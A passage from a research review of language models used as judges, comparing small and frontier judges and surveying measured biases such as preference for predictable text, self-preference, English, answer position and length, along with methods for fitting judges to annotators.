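Llama was less accurate than Qwen but more consistent. When each graded the same answer three times, Llama gave identical grades in 97.3% of cases and Qwen in 92.3%. Accuracy also depended on the task, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 for factual questions but only 0.16 and 0.13 for writing. All the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, so the results may not carry over to better answers. They also cannot show whether fine-tuning would have helped.

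Newer small models do much better where answers are easier to check. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 judges on eight benchmarks, three of them made up of mathematics problems. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and no training as a judge, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.6% of the time, and Qwen3-4B was less than two percentage points behind. For such tasks, the case for fine-tuning a judge is weaker than it was in 2023, when an untuned Mistral-7B could hardly produce a usable verdict.

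### The gap to frontier models

JudgeBench allows a rough comparison over time. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge scored 57.4%, about level with GPT-4o's 56.6%, although GPT-4o was judging its own answers. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini later reached 73.1% and 80.9% without being trained as judges. On a larger version of the set, JudgePanel judged 68.0% of the pairs correctly whichever answer came first. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a good specialised judge of 2026 had overtaken GPT-4o but still trailed the reasoning models of early 2025.

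None of these studies compares a fine-tuned judge with the frontier models of late 2026, so the current gap is unknown, though it is probably large on difficult questions. Tan and colleagues found that a model's overall accuracy as a judge was usually close to its accuracy in answering the same questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.3% as a judge and 64.6% when answering. Frontier models have since become far better at solving hard problems, and a small judge cannot gain that ability from examples of verdicts alone. On easier comparisons, such as those in RewardBench, there is little room for a gap.

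General models also keep the flexibility that the fine-tuned judges of 2023 had lost. *RTLC* (2026) reports raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on JudgeBench through prompting alone, by having it produce ten candidate judgements and then critique them. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, considered only prompted models as judges: Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. Three legal experts graded answers to at least a tenth of the questions in each area, and Gemini became the judge because its grades matched theirs most closely.

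## Where evaluators and people disagree in a regular way

Grading more summaries reduces the effect of a judge's random errors but not of its bias. Suppose people rate system A's summaries 0.1 points higher on average than system B's, and the judge's grades differ from theirs by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The measured gap between the systems has a standard error of 0.07 with 400 summaries per system and 0.014 with 10,000, so the judge can still detect the difference. But if the judge also grades every summary by B 0.2 points too high, perhaps because it overrates B's style, it will put B ahead by 0.1 on average, however many summaries it grades.

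Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 grade the same SummEval summaries several times. Its repeated grades agreed with one another less than human annotators' grades did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 compared with 0.66.

Repeating a judgement reveals random error but not bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that two prompted judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to this pattern. Both had repeat reliabilities above 0.95, but they were also the two judges most strongly influenced by the position of the answers.

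*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also separates bias from lack of ability. Accepting 7 as the square root of 36 is a failure of arithmetic, whereas dropping a correct verdict because the wrong answer cites an impressive book is bias. The paper's test set, JudgeBiasBench, therefore adds irrelevant features to answers and counts only pairs that the judge originally got right. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but failures of ability don't average out either, because a judge that cannot do arithmetic will favour whichever system makes the better-written mistakes.

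### Predictable text

A likelihood score favours predictable text by definition. A prompted judge may do so too, because the network that grades the summary also learned to predict text, and its internal state after reading the summary depends on how familiar the wording is. If familiar wording and good writing usually occurred together in training, familiarity could raise the grade even when the judge is asked about factual accuracy.

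Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured this effect. They rescaled the judge's grades and the human grades to the same mean and range, then computed

bias = ρ(log p(text | input, task), judge's grade − human grade)

where ρ is Spearman's correlation. A positive value means that the judge overrates probable texts, compared with people, and underrates improbable ones. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, with G-Eval's weighted average as the grade. They assessed sentences generated from data and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. GPT-3.5 did not return the probabilities needed, so Llama's stood in for them.

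Every measured bias was positive. On the generated sentences, GPT-3.5's bias was 0.43 for relevance, 0.40 for data coverage and 0.26 for fluency. Ohi and colleagues expected this order because fluency is more closely related to likelihood than coverage is.

Length may have inflated some of these figures. The formula uses the total log-probability, which falls as a text gets longer. A sentence that covers more of the data is usually longer, so people may give higher coverage grades to less probable sentences. A judge that graded at random would then show a positive bias, because its grades would not follow this pattern. GPT-3.5's coverage grades correlated with the human grades at only 0.20, so some of its apparent bias could be inaccuracy.

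As a remedy, Ohi and colleagues put worked examples with human grades in the prompt. They chose the eight training texts on which the judge's bias was most obvious, either probable texts that it had overrated or improbable ones that it had underrated. The comparison prompt had eight random examples:

| Judge and task | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Correlation with people, random | Correlation with people, chosen |
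|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sentences from data | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B, sentences from data | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, corrections | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B, corrections | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The chosen examples improved every figure, but most of GPT-3.5's bias remained. Of the eight changes in the table, only the rise from 0.48 to 0.58 was significant at the 5% level. The method also needs human grades for a training set, and eight examples take up a lot of space when each contains a whole news article.

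Stureborg and colleagues found the same preference on SummEval. They computed the perplexity of each summary with text-davinci-003 and averaged it over all summaries that received a given grade:

| Aspect | GPT-4 gave 2 | GPT-4 gave 5 | Experts gave 2 | Experts gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
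| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

For coherence, the perplexity gap between bad and good summaries was 2.81 with GPT-4's grades and 0.44 with the experts'. For fluency, the two gaps were nearly equal, which fits the order that Ohi and colleagues found. Stricter grading by GPT-4 may explain part of the coherence gap, since it would leave a smaller, more extreme group of good summaries. It would not explain why the summaries GPT-4 graded as bad had much higher perplexity than those the experts graded as bad, because stricter grading would make GPT-4's bad group larger and less extreme.

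GPT-4's coherence grades even varied with the perplexity of the source article. Summaries it graded 5 came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51, while those it graded 2 came from articles averaging 8.32. For summaries that experts graded 5 and 2, the averages were nearly the same, at 7.63 and 7.67. This part of the bias cancels out when all the summaries are of one article, but it can distort a comparison between systems tested on different articles.

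### A model's own text

A model's own answers are usually predictable to it, so a judge that favours predictable text should also favour its own. Likelihood scores have the same bias, and BARTScore's poor results on summaries written by another BART model may be an example.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena to measure how much language-model judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.4%) when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Three of the weaker models slightly undervalued their own answers.

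The measure partly reflects quality, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Some of the 278 votes against it were probably careless or a matter of taste, and a fair judge would also have sided with GPT-4 in many of those cases.

To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six open-weight judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and this preference was about as strong whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. The researchers conclude that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because they had no perplexities for it.

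Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program can establish the truth. Twelve models wrote code for problems from LiveCodeBench, then judged whether each piece of code would pass each test. The self-preference ratio divides the share of failed tests that a judge wrongly passes in its own code by the average share for unrelated models' code:

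| Judge | Wrongly passed, own code | Wrongly passed, unrelated models' code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 writes good code, so its mistakes are harder to spot than those of weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues compared it with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12. Favouritism may not explain the rest, because if GPT-5 misinterpreted a problem when it wrote the code, it may do so again when it judges.

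The same study tested the perplexity explanation on nine open-weight judges. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as "no commas". Predictability therefore does not seem to explain all of the self-preference on code, while little or no self-preference remained on the other two sets. The test is imperfect because a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable ones even within that quarter.

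Whether a judge recognises its own output may also matter. Pombal and colleagues asked the judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own code and 0.72 when it did not.

Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than a panel of five models did, after allowing for its general leniency. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the gap was 10.9 points. Using a panel reduces the bias. When five judges from different model families took a majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2. GPT-5 was one of the five, and the other judges shared some of its mistakes.

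### Separating self-preference from quality

A strong model should give its own answers high grades, so a high win rate alone proves nothing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract the win rate that the answers deserve. With δ for the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, b for the judge's bias towards itself, and σ for the function that turns a number into a probability, their score is

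DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

They estimated the second term from the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they call gold judgements. On 100 pairs, the gold judgements agreed with human choices 74% of the time, and the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%.

The correction can change whether a model appears to favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, below the 54.5% they received from the gold judgements. Without the gold judgements, Qwen would seem to favour itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%.

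Chen and colleagues also report that larger models are less biased. When paired with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 had a bias score of 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 14 billion. But when one model is much weaker, guessing can produce the same score as bias. A tiny model that deserves to win 8% of the time but judges by tossing a coin would pick itself 50% of the time and get a score of 42 points, without any preference for its own text. Guessing may account for most of the smallest model's score.

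A second experiment gives stronger evidence that familiar wording matters. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B's score then fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting could therefore help when style is irrelevant, but it would remove the differences that an evaluation of fluency is meant to measure.

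These studies tested general models as judges. A judge like PandaLM rarely grades its own answers, but it could favour the style of its base model or its teacher model. None of these experiments measured that effect.

### Answers in different languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether judges prefer answers in English. They used 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages, and each judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. In the mixed pairs, one answer was in English and the other was not. The preference for English is

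accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the right answer is in the other language

When the question was in English, most judges preferred an English answer to one in another language, although the prompt told them not to consider language. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B, a general multilingual model, still almost always favoured English. M-Prometheus-14B, a fine-tuned multilingual judge, reversed its preference and almost always favoured the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Prometheus judges had only compared answers in the same language during training.

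Judges' preference for English answers could be another form of their preference for predictable text, since most models predict English best. Zhou and colleagues fitted two regressions to each judge's preferences, one using only the difference in log-perplexity between the answers and one that also used their language. Adding language improved the fit, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese, so perplexity is not the whole explanation.

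For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the perplexity difference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. This also suggests that a fine-tuned judge can favour predictable text, though the study had no human preferences for comparison.

The study may underestimate how much perplexity explains. GPT-4.1 first rewrote the answers to fit each judge's usual style, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could add noise. Models also split some languages into many more tokens than others, which changes the per-token average used to calculate perplexity. Any resulting errors in the perplexities leave more for the language variable to explain. The judges probably have a preference that perplexity doesn't account for, but its exact size is uncertain.

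### Position and length

Position bias affects judges that compare answers in one prompt. A likelihood score or a separate grade for each answer cannot have it. Norman and colleagues measured it on MT-Bench for 21 prompted judges, showing each pair in both orders and computing how far the first position's share of wins was from one half:

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
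| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

A bias of 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the time. GPT-5.4's bias was nearly twice GPT-4o's, so newer models were not always less biased.

The direction of position bias can change with the task, so a measurement on one test may not hold on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite on SummEval. GPT-4o-mini did not choose the same summary in both orders on 329 pairs, and it chose the second position both times on 273 of them and the first on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, chose the second position both times on 794 SummEval pairs and the first on one.

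Fine-tuned judges also have position bias. Even after training on both answer orders, JudgeLM changed some verdicts when the answers were swapped, though part of this may be random error.

Putting the answers in random order turns position bias into random error across many pairs. The bias then pulls win rates towards 50% but no longer favours one system. Judging each pair in both orders also reduces the bias in that pair's result.

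Order also matters when a judge grades several aspects of a text in one response. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 grade coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance one after another. Its coherence and consistency grades correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the human grades, so the first grade had evidently influenced the second. With GPT-3.5, the Kendall correlation with experts on coherence was 0.40 when coherence came first and 0.37 when it came last. Asking about each aspect separately, as G-Eval does, avoids this.

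Length bias seems to have shrunk. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they used a single prompt, and a raw correlation doesn't separate bias from a preference for better answers. If the longer answers in a test set are better, a fair judge should choose them more often, and a judge with a correlation of zero would be undervaluing them.

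Whether people prefer longer answers depends on the data. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that preferred answers tended to be wordier in the Nectar collection and less wordy in part of another, PPE. The same judge could look biased towards length on one and against it on the other.

JudgeBiasBench avoids this problem by changing an irrelevant feature of an answer and using a strong model to check that the better answer is still better. Zhou, Huang and their co-workers found significant biases both in judges that write verdicts and in fine-tuned models that only output a score. Training the judges on answers with such features added reduced their biases and largely preserved their general accuracy.

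### Fitting a judge to one group of annotators

Some regular disagreements come from how a particular group of people uses a scale. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained language-model judges to follow one group's ratings without changing the models' weights. Three annotators each rated replies by shopping chatbots from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The training set had 9,615 replies and the test set had 1,941.

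Soft prompt tuning puts 32 trainable vectors in front of the prompt. They have the same form as the vectors that represent ordinary tokens but don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these vectors, to make the annotators' grade more probable. Each aspect has its own set.

The trained vectors improved agreement for all four models on all three aspects. The largest gain was for Qwen 3.5 0.8B on bias, where Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.76 to 0.75. An alpha that negative means systematic disagreement, and some of the disagreement had simple causes. On the toxicity scale, for example, 5 meant harmless, but Llama 3.1 8B seems to have sometimes used 5 to mean toxic. Reversing its grades, with no other change, raised alpha from −0.54 to 0.39.

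Better instructions also improved agreement much. With the annotators' full guideline, Llama's alpha for toxicity was 0.64, and Qwen 3.5 9B's rose from −0.40 to 0.76. The trained vectors did better still. With them, Qwen 3.5 9B beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on every aspect, but the comparison favours Qwen because the two GPT models had only the short rubric and no training examples.

The vectors' benefit partly carried over to ToxiGen, a separate collection of toxic and harmless statements. All four models improved there, and the best adapted judge reached an alpha of 0.62, but agreement was lower than on the chatbot replies.

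The training target was the rounded average of three ratings, so a reply rated 1, 3 and 5 has the same target as one rated 3 by all three people. A judge that outputs 3 for both counts as fully correct, although it matches only one of the three people on the first reply. Training a judge to match any one person would require separate labels.

Cao and colleagues studied what judges disagree about when they prefer different answers. They had 21 judges choose between answers in 50,013 pairs and separately compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. After leaving out two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs selected because models disagreed about them, agreeing on 92.8% of the attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of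 the winners.

This suggests that evaluators often detect the same differences but weigh them differently. Despite the high average, agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2% among judges that chose different winners, so some disagreements were about what was true.

Cao and colleagues then left each judge's attribute comparisons unchanged and learned new weights from a dataset's own labels. With d for the comparisons and w for the weights, the model is

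p(A is better) = σ(b + w · d)

where b is a constant. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, this worked better than fine-tuning on all four models that they compared, while fine-tuning on the full data was better on three of the four. Comparing 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 requests per pair. A version with six attributes needs only 12.

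The weights also reflect the choice of annotators, because labels from a different group, such as SummEval's crowd workers instead of its experts, would produce different weights. A majority label also hides disagreement within a group. If five of seven people prefer answer A, a judge that picks A is counted as right, even though the other two would say it was wrong.
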